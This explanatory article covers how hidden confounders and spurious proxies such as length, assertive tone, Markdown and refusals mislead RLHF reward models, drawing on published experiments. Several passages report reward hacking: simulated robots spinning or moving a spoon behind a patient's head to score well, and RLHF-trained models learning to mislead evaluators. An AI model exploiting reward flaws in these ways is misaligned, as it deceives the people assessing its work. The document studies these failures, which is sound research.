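# Detecting hidden confounders behind spurious proxies in reward models

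## How a hidden common cause can mislead a reward model

A reward model is a program that scores an AI system's responses, giving higher scores to those that people are more likely to prefer. Developers fit it to a record of human choices and then use its scores to train a language model, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF to work from 2011, when two research groups independently proposed inferring an agent's goal from comparisons between its behaviours. The older practice was to write the reward by hand, and these rewards often gave high scores to behaviour that merely tended to accompany success.

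A reward model may favour long responses, bullet points or a confident tone, although none of these makes a response better. Such features are called spurious proxies. They can arise from a hidden common cause, which is an unrecorded factor that, for example, makes responses longer and also makes people approve of them. Causal inference, the part of statistics that studies the effects of changing something, has many tools for such problems. It is harder than it looks to determine whether those tools can show that a hidden common cause has misled a particular reward model, and most of the difficulty already appears in a toy example with two features.

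### How a reward model learns from choices

A reward model is trained on a preference dataset, which contains prompts, a pair of responses to each, and a label for the response chosen by an annotator, usually a person but sometimes another AI model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. We call the recorded choice or rating *approval*. It is a measurement of how good the response is and, like any measurement, it can be inaccurate.

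To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove its last layer and attach a part that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and response y. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns two such numbers into a probability:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training then adjusts the model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss over all pairs:

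Loss = −Σ log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))

The probabilities depend only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so the data cannot determine the scores' absolute level. More importantly, the loss has no term for why the annotator chose a response. Any feature of the text that helps predict the label lowers the loss, so the model will learn to use it.

The scores then drive the training of the policy, the language model that people will actually use. Developers look for the policy π that maximises

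E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

which is the average reward minus a penalty for straying from a reference model. (KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two probability distributions differ, and τ sets the strength of the penalty.) The penalty slows the policy's drift towards whatever scores well, but a reward model that pays half a point for each extra paragraph will still tend to yield a policy that writes extra paragraphs. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and fits the policy to the choices directly. An implicit reward remains: the log of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability for a response, times a constant. The loss has the same form, and the problem carries over.

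### Confounders, mediators and interventions

In a causal diagram, arrows run from causes to their effects. If one arrow runs from *source* (the model that wrote the response) to *length* and another from source to *approval*, source is a confounder, a common cause that makes length and approval correlate even though neither affects the other. If the dataset has no column for source, the confounder is hidden.

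Length may also raise approval by giving an impression of effort. That impression is then a mediator, a step through which length has its effect. An analyst who wants the total effect of length should adjust for the confounder but not the mediator, since holding the mediator fixed would remove the part of the effect that passes through it.

An intervention sets length deliberately, by padding or trimming the response, and so cuts every arrow that leads into length. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, writes the contrast as P(Y | X) against P(Y | do(X)): what one sees among long responses, against what one would see after making responses long. Confounders drive the two apart. If the dataset does record the confounder Z, and no other confounder is lurking, the back-door formula gets from seeing to doing:

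P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z)

In words: compare long with short inside each group, then average over the groups in their overall proportions.

Published causal diagrams of reward models often show what affects the model's score, so a separate diagram is needed to show what led annotators to approve a response. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), the prompt and response contain both factors that matter for the true reward and factors that don't, such as length, and arrows run from both kinds of factor to the model's score. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), the response affects the score both directly and through a mediator, a set of neurons whose activity tracks known biases.

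### A careful model and a careless one

Suppose half the responses in a dataset come from a careful model and half from a careless one.

| | Careful model | Careless model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses that are long | 80% | 20% |
| Share of responses that are correct | 90% | 50% |

Within each model's output, length and correctness are independent. Annotators care only about correctness and approve 80% of correct responses and 20% of incorrect ones.

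Four fifths of the long responses come from the careful model, so 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of them are correct, compared with 58% of short responses. Annotators therefore approve 0.82 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.2 = 69.2% of long responses and 54.8% of short ones. Length has no effect on approval despite this 14.4-point difference. The back-door formula shows this once the data records which model wrote each response. Annotators approve 74% of the careful model's responses and 50% of the careless model's, regardless of length, so padding or trimming every response in the dataset would leave approval at 62%.

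The same thing happens with pairs of responses. Suppose correctness adds 1.39 points of true reward, so a correct response beats an incorrect one 80% of the time, and length adds nothing. If we draw one long and one short response independently, the long one wins 57.2% of the time. A reward model whose only input is length would fit these choices by giving long responses 0.29 extra points.

A real reward model takes the whole text as input. If it could judge correctness perfectly, length would add no information and get no weight. When its judgement is imperfect, length provides further evidence of correctness. Suppose the model has an internal signal of correctness that is right three times in four, whatever the length. Where the signal is positive, annotators approve 75.9% of long responses and 68.3% of short ones. Where it is negative, they approve 56.2% of long responses and 38.9% of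 short ones. If the only goal is to predict approval, the model should therefore give length some weight.

Fokoué simulated a case in which a hidden variable, the user's engagement, drives both the quality and the length of a response. Preference depends on quality alone, with a weight of 2. A regression of preference on length and a noisy measure of quality gives length a weight of about 0.53. Fokoué brings that weight back to about zero by removing whatever length predicts. This correction works because Fokoué built the simulation and so knows which feature is spurious.

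Collecting more of the same data may not help. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proves that when DPO is applied to policies that are log-linear in their features, and score differences are assumed to stay small, features with no bearing on preference generically get weight even with unlimited data. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes the two ways this can happen. Either chosen responses have more of the feature on average, or differences in the feature correlate with differences in quality and pick up some of their predictive power.

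The theorem holds only generically. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and the model has every quality feature without error, the two contributions cancel and the spurious weight is zero. This is a textbook property of maximum likelihood, and it matches the perfect judge of correctness in the toy example. The theorem applies when these conditions fail, which is probably most of the time. The LessWrong post *Tie Training Can Make DPO/RLHF-Trained AIs Generalize Better* reports that, in a neural-network experiment from the same project, accuracy on test data with the correlations reversed stayed around 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

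Some real preference data comes from a setup close to the careful and careless models. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) examines a method for building preference data without annotators. For each prompt, the method takes one response from a larger model and one from a smaller model of the same family, and labels the larger model's response as chosen. Which model wrote a response therefore determines its label and also affects its style. The chosen response was the longer one in about 82% of pairs from Qwen3 models and 87% of pairs from Gemma 2 models. If one model shows a feature with probability p and the other independently shows it with probability q, the feature alone predicts the label with accuracy 1/2 + |p − q|/2. With the toy figures of 0.8 and 0.2, that accuracy would be 80%.

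Length was not the only stylistic difference between chosen and rejected responses. In the OLMo 2 pairs, the chosen response was longer less than half the time, yet a classifier given only formatting marks could still tell the two apart on maths problems, with a score of 83% where 50% is chance. For another pair of models it scored 100%. A small OLMo 2 model gained 4.8 points on average when trained on the original data, which used many source models and an AI judge, but lost 0.1 points when trained on the two-model versions. Curci and colleagues did not alter the style features and retrain, so their evidence that style was the cause is indirect. They also concede that mixing in more models would not break a link that holds across models in general, such as stronger models writing longer answers. The people who built these datasets knew the common cause, but the model in training did not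 have it as an input.

### Three situations that look alike

In the toy example, length only shares a cause with approval. Padding a response would not move a single annotator.

In a different case, one model writes every response, and hurried annotators approve 69.2% of long responses and 54.8% of short ones because length impresses them. Length then causes approval, so there is no confounder to find and looking for one wastes time. The problem is that approval is a flawed measure of quality here.

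Or suppose the extra length consists of steps the reader needs in order to understand the answer. Then length, or the content that adds it, is part of the answer's quality, and the reward model should reward it.

A table of length against approval would look the same under all three explanations, so no amount of data on those two variables can tell them apart. An experiment can partly distinguish them by lengthening responses in the same way that the dataset's long responses are longer. Approval will stay the same if length merely shares a cause with it, and rise otherwise. A rise could come from either empty or useful length, and telling those apart requires a measure of quality that doesn't come from the same annotators' approval.

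Researchers too often conflate features that only correlate with quality and features that annotators prefer for their own sake. Moya and colleagues assume that changing a spurious feature leaves human preferences unchanged, which limits their theory to the first kind. Yet when they explain where spurious features come from, they mention annotators who prefer longer or more formal responses even when the content is equally good, and those annotators would violate the assumption. A commenter on the tie-training post asked about outcomes that look good to a fallible judge but aren't good. According to the reply, there are two separate problems. The model may put weight on looking good even when the labels track real goodness perfectly, which is the problem the post's method addresses. Judges can also be fooled themselves, which makes the labels wrong.

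### Causes in the text and causes outside it

"Hidden" means missing from the data under analysis, and things go missing in two quite different ways.

Some hidden causes are present in the text, but the analyst has not recorded them as features. In the toy dataset, an analyst who has recorded only length and approval is missing correctness, which someone could go back and check in the responses. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) describes the general situation, in which a reader takes in the feature under study and many other attributes from the same words, and all of them can affect the reader's reaction. The remedy is to measure the missing attributes, which may be laborious but is possible in principle.

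Other hidden causes lie outside the text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, get responses full of jargon, and like jargon more than other users do. Their expertise shapes both the response and their approval of it. A user's aims work the same way. The prompt may hint at a user's expertise or aims, but reading the response more closely won't reveal them. The analyst needs new data about people, an experiment, or an assumption, and without these may have to settle for bounds, a range of values the true effect could take.

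The source model in the toy example falls between the two. It is not a property of any response, but the formatting classifier showed that it can leave traces throughout the text.

### What random sampling does and doesn't fix

Preference datasets arguably already contain an experiment. For each prompt, the developer samples responses from a model at random, so chance decides which responses the annotator compares. It remains to be seen how far this randomness rules out a hidden common cause.

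Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat the prompt and its two responses as a treatment, in the medical sense, and the annotator's choice as the outcome. Each annotator has a potential choice for every pair they might have faced, and the dataset contains only the choice for the pair they did face. For observed frequencies to stand in for causal effects, two substantive assumptions must hold. Unconfoundedness requires that the texts an annotator receives be independent of the choices that annotator would make, so that no unrecorded cause links the two. Overlap requires that every relevant combination of features and circumstances have some chance of occurring. The toy dataset passes on overlap, though long incorrect responses make up only 9% of it. (Real features of text can be so entangled that some combinations hardly ever turn up.)

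Randomly sampling responses rules out much of the possible confounding, because an annotator's expertise, mood or aims cannot influence which responses are sampled for a given prompt. If the annotator wrote the prompt, their aims can still affect the responses through it. But for a fixed prompt, the difference in approval between two whole texts is a causal effect of the texts.

Sampling, however, randomises only whole texts. When responses are drawn at random from the careful and careless models, the long ones are still correct 82% of the time, against 58% for the short ones, because random sampling doesn't separate a response's length from its other features. This can also happen with a single model, since a response in which it works through the problem may be both longer and more likely to be right. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) explains that analysts of text experiments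 can usually randomise only whole texts, while their questions concern features within the texts that they cannot set directly. They therefore have to assume that whatever else in the text affects readers is uncorrelated with the features under study. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) takes the other common approach, adjusting for a numerical summary of the rest of the text, including its length, content and style, and assuming that the summary omits nothing relevant. Random sampling guarantees neither assumption. The alternative is to rewrite the text so that only one feature changes, if a rewriter can do that.

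### An early demonstration with robots

Before most of the work on chatbots, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem on simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, which they describe as the first systematic study of it. Researchers studying imitation already used "causal confusion" to describe a model that comes to depend on spurious correlations in its training data. The paper's causal diagram includes nuisance features that don't affect the true reward but may correlate with features that do, possibly through a shared cause or biases in how the data was generated. A second version adds features that affect the true reward but that the learner cannot observe.

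In one study, researchers generated preference labels from a known reward function, trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons, and then trained robots on the learned rewards. The reward models seemed to perform very well on comparisons held back for testing.

| Task | Test accuracy of the reward model | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
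| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reaching arm folded up and spun because high speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data. Removing the irrelevant features from the reward model's input greatly improved performance on that task. The feeding robot failed because its reward model had learned the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance, so moving the spoon behind the patient's head scored even better than feeding the patient. This error involves a relevant feature in the wrong form and doesn't require a confounder. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model in a further test on the feeding task, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%.

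High test accuracy is therefore weak evidence of which features a reward model relies on. But the study did not detect hidden confounders. Its diagram includes a shared cause as one possible origin of the correlations, and the experiments do not depend on it. They could show the failure clearly because the true reward was available for comparison and the labels came from a formula rather than from annotators, who might have had their own preferences.

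With human approval and no true reward to check against, any suspected case raises three questions, and they need separate answers:

1. What does the model reward?
2. Why did the annotators approve?
3. Is an unrecorded common cause involved?

It is easy to confuse whether a reward model rewards length with why it does. If padding a thousand responses raises their scores, the training data may have had a confounder, or the annotators may simply have liked long answers.

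## Assertive answers and the errors annotators miss

Researchers can investigate whether annotators simply like a feature by studying people, without training a reward model. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) did this for assertiveness in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They suspected that readers more readily believe claims made in a confident tone, and that annotators would therefore miss mistakes in assertive answers.

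### The hidden instructions

Hosking and colleagues asked five language models to summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They added an extra instruction to some prompts. One told the model to sound cautious and uncertain, as if it did not know the topic, and another told it to sound authoritative and persuasive. Two more asked for very simple or very technical language. Annotators saw the original prompt and the response, but not the added instruction.

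Three separate groups of crowdworkers judged the resulting 1,500 outputs. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another marked whether each output contained particular errors, such as factual mistakes or repetition. The third rated how assertive and how complex each output was. The authors also checked 300 outputs for each type of error themselves.

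The two sets of labels for factual errors moved in opposite directions:

| Hidden instruction | Outputs in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Outputs in which the authors marked one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' column alone would be weak evidence that they miss errors in assertive answers, because a model told to sound knowledgeable might actually make fewer mistakes. The authors did find fewer factual errors in the technical answers than in the simple ones. But their labels count against that explanation, because crowdworkers marked errors at more than half the authors' rate in cautious answers and at less than a tenth of it in assertive ones.

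The authors' labels are a shaky standard of truth, though. The 300 checks cover five settings, and the percentages are consistent with 6 errors in 48 cautious answers, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones. By a rough calculation, the gap between crowdworkers and authors is 17 points wider for assertive answers than for cautious ones, a little over twice the standard error of that difference. The 6-point widening from ordinary to assertive answers could easily be chance. The authors also knew their own hypothesis, and blinding would hardly have helped, since an answer's tone reveals the instruction behind it. The comparison exaggerates the effect if they searched assertive answers harder for errors, but understates it if assertive prose fooled them too.

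### What changed besides the tone

The experimenters' instructions changed more than tone. Refusals rose from 3.5% of outputs to 24% when the model had to sound uncertain. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model gave a recipe under the assertive instruction. Under the cautious instruction, it claimed little knowledge of sloe gin and described ordinary gin instead. An annotator may prefer the recipe without caring about tone.

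Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main comparison of error rates and report that including them makes no important difference. But if a cautious model refuses the questions it would have got wrong, leaving out refusals keeps only its answers to easier questions, which explains part of its low error rate.

The link between assertiveness and approval is less certain than the link between assertiveness and missed errors. Assertiveness ratings correlated 0.68 with overall quality scores, and complexity ratings 0.53. Hosking and colleagues concede that they cannot tell which way the causation runs, because good answers may strike people as assertive. The wording of the question adds to the problem, because the third group rated how "assertive and persuasive" a response was, and persuasiveness overlaps with quality. Comparing quality scores between instructions is more informative.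 Scores were lowest under the cautious instruction and slightly higher than usual under the assertive one, although refusals and missing recipes could account for much of that.

### Later experiments on confidence

An experimenter can avoid the bundling by keeping the answer fixed and changing only a cue about confidence. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, did this with 5,151 American adults. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. The answer was right for some participants and wrong for others, and most also saw a cue that signalled high or low confidence.

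Warren and colleagues found that high confidence raised the perceived accuracy of answers from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale, and that being correct raised it by almost exactly the same amount. Both effects are small. They found no interaction between the two, so there was no sign that the confidence cue helped right answers more than wrong ones. Only one of the four types of cue put the confidence into words, for example by adding that plant experts agree; the others were labels, percentages and bubbles beneath the answer. The study is therefore better evidence about confidence in general than about an assertive style of writing. When participants learned whether the answer was right, their trust fell further after a confident error than after a hesitant one. An annotator who never learns the right answer has no such reason to lower their trust.

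Evidence on wording suggests that people mark down hedging more than they reward strong certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that annotators in existing preference datasets were biased against expressions of doubt, and that phrases of strong certainty appeared slightly more often in rejected responses than in chosen ones. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, likewise note that people rely on plain answers even more than on answers with phrases such as "definitely". This fits the quality scores in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, which the cautious instruction lowered most.

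Hedges can also be useful if they appear on the answers that are wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) added hedges to exactly the turns on which the AI was wrong, and people's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%. When the system placed hedges according to its own uncertainty, 13 of the 42 hedges fell on correct turns. Acceptance of the errors it flagged fell by about 16 points, which was not statistically significant. With so few turns, the non-significant result is only weak evidence that such hedges have no effect.

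The penalty for hedging also varies. In Rathi and colleagues' experiment, bilingual speakers discounted expressions of doubt more in Japanese than in English, and their paper cites a study by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which medium uncertainty increased trust. Relying on an answer also differs from approving of it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) did measure approval. Participants found an assistant instructed to put accuracy before agreement less satisfying and less respectful than the same model without those instructions, although it held on to correct answers better under pressure. But its instructions also included disagreeing when appropriate and pointing out problems in users' reasoning, so participants may have disliked the criticism, regardless of how confident it sounded.

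### A true statement under the wrong prompt

An earlier round of Hosking and colleagues' study, with 900 outputs, tested annotators' attention by sometimes showing them a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. As expected, annotators rated these mismatched responses as less relevant. They also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although a true statement stays true under the wrong prompt and the instructions told annotators to look facts up and judge them regardless of the request.

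This serves as a negative control, a comparison in which no effect should appear, so that any effect points to a fault in the study. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025), in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, define a version that fits well, the "null contrast-control", in which researchers assume that the difference between two conditions is zero. If F(matched) and F(mismatched) are the true factual error rates of the same responses under the right and the wrong prompt, the assumption is

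F(mismatched) − F(matched) = 0

The annotators' ratings gave a difference above zero.

Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, set two conditions for a valid negative control. The first is that no real causal effect exists. This is a little doubtful here, since two of the three tasks took their facts from the prompt. An annotator who sees a summary of one news article beside a different article may be unable to check it, and may reasonably mark it as wrong. The second condition is that the control has the same bias as the comparison of interest. A response to the wrong question is obviously bad, and the bias it provokes may be much weaker among ordinary responses. Bots and colleagues stress that nobody can verify this condition from the data.

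A failed negative control also doesn't identify the fault, because measurement error can produce the same signal as a hidden confounder (Penning de Vries and Groenwold, 2023, *Negative controls*). In this experiment, the facts stayed the same while the ratings of them changed, so the fault is in the measurement.

### The general impression

Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators form an opinion of a response at first sight, which then influences how they judge each type of error. Psychologists call this the halo effect, a term that *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces to Thorndike in 1920. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (Li and Chaturvedi, 2026) found a similar weakness in AI judges, whose scores on one criterion commonly depend on a text's quality on the others.

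The impression cannot affect every judgement equally, because annotators did not mark down mismatched responses for repetition, refusal or formatting. Refusals are obvious, while facts take work to check, and annotators agreed far more about refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors (0.64). Annotators may rely on the impression mainly when checking is laborious. Warren and colleagues also found an uneven effect. A high-confidence cue raised perceived accuracy but had no detectable effect on whether participants thought they had enough information to judge the answer.

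Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, came closer to manipulating a general impression experimentally. They gave 162 participants an accurate, overly favourable or overly unfavourable description of an AI model, then had them use the model for three tasks. Before use, participants who read the favourable description rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, against 4.79 for those who read the unfavourable one. The gap narrowed with use but did not close, while the quality of the work depended only on which model participants had actually used. An impression can therefore shift several ratings without any change in the model. However, the experiment concerned impressions of a whole model, and participants did not check individual responses for errors.

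If ratings correlate partly because the same annotator gives them all, splitting them up should weaken the correlation. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, reports that judgements of different criteria are less correlated when collected in separate tasks. Similarly, Hosking and colleagues found that errors almost always correlated more strongly with quality scores from the people who had marked those errors than with scores from the separate group. They attribute this to priming, meaning that a list of errors changes what people look for, but the pattern would be the same if an annotator's overall impression shaped both judgements.

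### Is assertiveness a confounder?

Hosking and colleagues varied the assertiveness of answers, or at least the instruction that produced it, and annotators' judgements changed. Assertiveness is therefore a cause of approval, like length in the example of the hurried annotators, and we don't need a hidden common cause to explain the result. The paper calls assertiveness a confounder, but that is the wrong word when the question is whether assertiveness raises approval.

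The word "confounder" fits better when an analyst uses crowdworkers' error marks to estimate how much a factual error lowers the quality score. Assertiveness may influence both the marks and the scores, which would confound the comparison. Even then it would not be hidden, because the third group rated it.

The general impression is a better candidate for a hidden common cause. Nobody recorded it, and it could push one annotator's ratings of factuality, contradiction and quality in the same direction. A developer who checks approval against the same annotator's factuality ratings would therefore get less independent confirmation than it appears. However, the impression also mediates the text's effect on approval, so a developer who wants to measure the total effect of an assertive tone should not adjust for it. One annotator's private impression also cannot explain the 0.68 correlation, because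 different people supplied the two ratings. The explanation must involve something in the text that affects many readers similarly.

The negative control is thus evidence that the ratings share a hidden cause, but it does not measure that cause or show that it misled a reward model, since Hosking and colleagues did not train one. They noticed that Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same quality score. They call this evidence preliminary, and the models also differed in other ways. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) later found that evaluators accepted more wrong outputs as correct after a model was trained with RLHF.

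Reward models, like annotators, seem to penalize hedging. Every model tested in *One Bias After Another* (2026) preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. As with length, the models could have learned this from annotators who marked down hedging itself, or from data in which hedged answers were more often wrong.

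## Features that predict preference in seven feedback datasets

Hosking and colleagues suspected in advance that assertiveness was a confounder and designed an experiment to test it. A developer with an existing preference dataset rarely knows every feature that might be a confounder. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that finds features automatically and measures how well each predicts annotators' choices.

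The researchers applied their method to seven datasets. In LMArena, users of a public website vote between two chatbots' answers. HH-RLHF contains judgements of how helpful and harmless an assistant is. In PRISM and Community Alignment, annotators start conversations about values. The Reddit dataset contains comparisons of people's comments based on their votes. The other two are PKU-SafeRLHF and a mixture called Tulu 3. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, because correctness might dominate those choices and their method would probably not detect it.

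### From pairs of responses to named features

The method starts with text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Each response gets 1,536 numbers, and subtracting one response's list from the other's gives a numerical summary of how the two differ:

e_Δ = e_A − e_B

People can't interpret the individual numbers in e_Δ, so Movva and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that summarises each input with a few active features and then reconstructs the input from that summary. Theirs has 32 features, of which about 4 are active for a typical pair. A feature is positive if response A has more of some property, negative if B has more, and zero if the pair doesn't differ in that way. Because so few features can be active at once, each has to capture a difference that recurs across many pairs.

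The autoencoder trains without preference labels, so its features show how a dataset's responses differ, regardless of which ones people chose. These differences matter because a dataset can only reveal preferences about things that vary between its responses. PRISM's responses come from 21 language models and differ mostly in tone, style and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's responses come from a single model, prompted for four answers with "diverse values", and differ mostly in content.

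Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes how the responses differ. Another model checks the description by marking which response in each of 300 other pairs fits it better. The researchers keep a feature if these marks correlate significantly with its values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass. The mean correlation is only 0.33, and by a rough calculation 0.18 would be enough to pass. A name such as "refuses user's request" therefore only loosely describes what the feature measures.

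Finally, the researchers run a separate logistic regression for each feature z_j:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + β_j z_j + γ ℓ_Δ)

Here ℓ_Δ is the difference in word count, so β_j measures how well the feature predicts the choice when length is held constant. For readability, each β_j is converted into a change in win rate, which compares pairs where A has more of the feature with pairs where B does.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (points) |
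|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Answers directly with practical suggestions | +36 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

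The order of the two responses is random, so a change of −31 points means that refusals win about 35% of these comparisons when both responses are the same length. HH-RLHF's annotators, by contrast, tended to choose responses that deflected unethical requests.

Movva and colleagues also entered all of a dataset's features into one regression to measure how well they jointly predict preference. Averaged over five datasets, the regression's AUC was 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same choices. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The features did almost as well as the reward model on LMArena (0.700 against 0.716) but much worse on HH-RLHF (0.587 against 0.789).

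Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing. About 60% of these explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's four most active features, compared with 33% for four random inactive ones. This is modest support, because an explanation counted as a match if it mentioned the same topic, even when the annotator liked something the regression predicted people would dislike.

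### What one feature plus length leaves out

Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure that the features causally affect preference. They note that models can learn a feature whether or not it does, which is why such lists are useful to developers. But a list of predictive features doesn't show why annotators chose as they did.

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) illustrates the difficulty of inferring the reason for a choice with a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. The student probably chose Brown for its small classes, not because its name comes earlier in the alphabet. People know this from experience, but a standard preference model treats both reasons as equally plausible.

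A regression on one feature plus length has a specific version of this problem. Suppose that choices really depend on two features and on length, and use a linear model for simplicity:

y = β_j z_j + β_k z_k + γ ℓ_Δ + noise

If the analyst leaves out z_k, the coefficient on z_j becomes, on average,

β_j + β_k δ

where δ is the amount by which z_k changes with z_j among pairs with the same length difference. The second term is the bias from the omitted feature. It disappears only if z_k has no effect on choices or is unrelated to z_j once length is held constant. (In a logistic regression the formula is only approximate.)

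The sustainability result probably contains such a bias. About 75% of Community Alignment's annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so a general dislike of environmentalism would be surprising. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the user's request. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response recommended renting or buying second-hand for environmental reasons.

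Suppose, with invented numbers, that answering the question directly raises the win rate by 50 percentage points and mentioning sustainability has no effect. If responses that mention sustainability are 60 percentage points less likely to be direct, the regression will still give sustainability an effect of 50 × (−0.6) = −30 points, which is close to the real figure.

The way Community Alignment generated its responses suggests a hidden common cause. A model told to produce answers with diverse values may build one of them around the environment, which could both add sustainability to the text and pull the answer away from the question. This is the most plausible hidden confounder in the paper, but the researchers inferred it from reading examples and did not test it. They could test it by adding a brief mention of sustainability to answers that already address the request. Annotators' values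 may also matter, since the size of the effect varied significantly with their politics and country. However, annotators started their own conversations, so this variation may reflect differences in what they asked about.

An analyst who suspects a particular confounder can test for it. LMArena users tended to vote against responses that avoided sexual content, perhaps only because they disliked refusals. Movva and colleagues controlled for the refusal feature, and separately removed every pair with an explicit refusal. The preference persisted both times, so refusals alone don't explain it.

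They also entered the ten strongest features of each of five datasets into joint regressions, and 47 of the 50 remained significant, so most of the features are not duplicates of one another. But a joint regression adjusts only for the features it contains. On HH-RLHF, the reward model's much higher AUC shows that the text contains a lot of predictive information that the features miss, and any of it could be confounding them. The small gap on LMArena doesn't rule out confounding either, since a proxy that closely follows the real cause will predict choices almost as well as the cause does.

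Asking people for their reasons can also narrow down the possible explanations for their choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues let participants correct the preferences that a model had inferred from each choice. The corrections improved predictions of later choices about moral dilemmas and films. People's answers contain information that their choices lack, though people can be wrong about their own reasons.

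### When controlling for length misleads

Response length is partly a result of the other features. A fuller explanation takes more words, and annotators often prefer longer responses. If the extra words themselves impress annotators, length mediates the explanation's effect on preference, and an analyst who wants to estimate the total effect should not control for length.

The control can also create an effect where none exists. Suppose Markdown adds 50 words of headings and labels to a response without changing its content, and annotators care only about content. Then

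length = content + 50 × Markdown

If every 10 words of content add one point to the win rate, the contribution of content is

0.1 × content = 0.1 × length − 5 × Markdown

A regression on Markdown and length will give Markdown an estimated effect of −5 points, even though adding Markdown to a response would change nothing. The estimate is wrong because the regression compares responses of equal length, and the formatted ones have 50 fewer words of content.

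Movva and colleagues' results for Reddit show how hard such coefficients are to interpret. With length held constant, the feature described as concise, direct advice gains 31 points, and the feature described as a long, detailed explanation or anecdote gains 29. Another feature, described as detailed responses of several sentences, loses 10. A comment can't be made longer and more detailed without adding words, so either these features measure something other than length or their descriptions don't fit them well.

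Refusals pose a similar problem because they are often short. The 31-point penalty therefore relies on either comparisons with unusually brief answers or the assumption that length has the same effect across its whole range. But leaving length out of the model risks confounding by length. Analysts have to decide which effect they want to estimate and draw a causal diagram before choosing the controls.

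### Flipping a thousand labels

In their one intervention, Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected labels on the LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. In these pairs, one response typically refused a toxic request and the other complied. The researchers then trained a reward model on the altered data and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models.

The model trained on the original labels answered only 8.9% of the safety questions correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing. After 1,000 flips, accuracy rose to 46.2%. The paper reports this as a "+37%" safety gain, meaning 37 percentage points. Performance on the benchmark's other subjects stayed within the original model's margin of error.

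The researchers changed the labels themselves, so the experiment supports the conclusion that training on these pairs' labels caused the reward model to score unsafe answers highly. Random label noise would tend to pull accuracy towards 25%, not far past it, so the gain very likely depends on these particular pairs.

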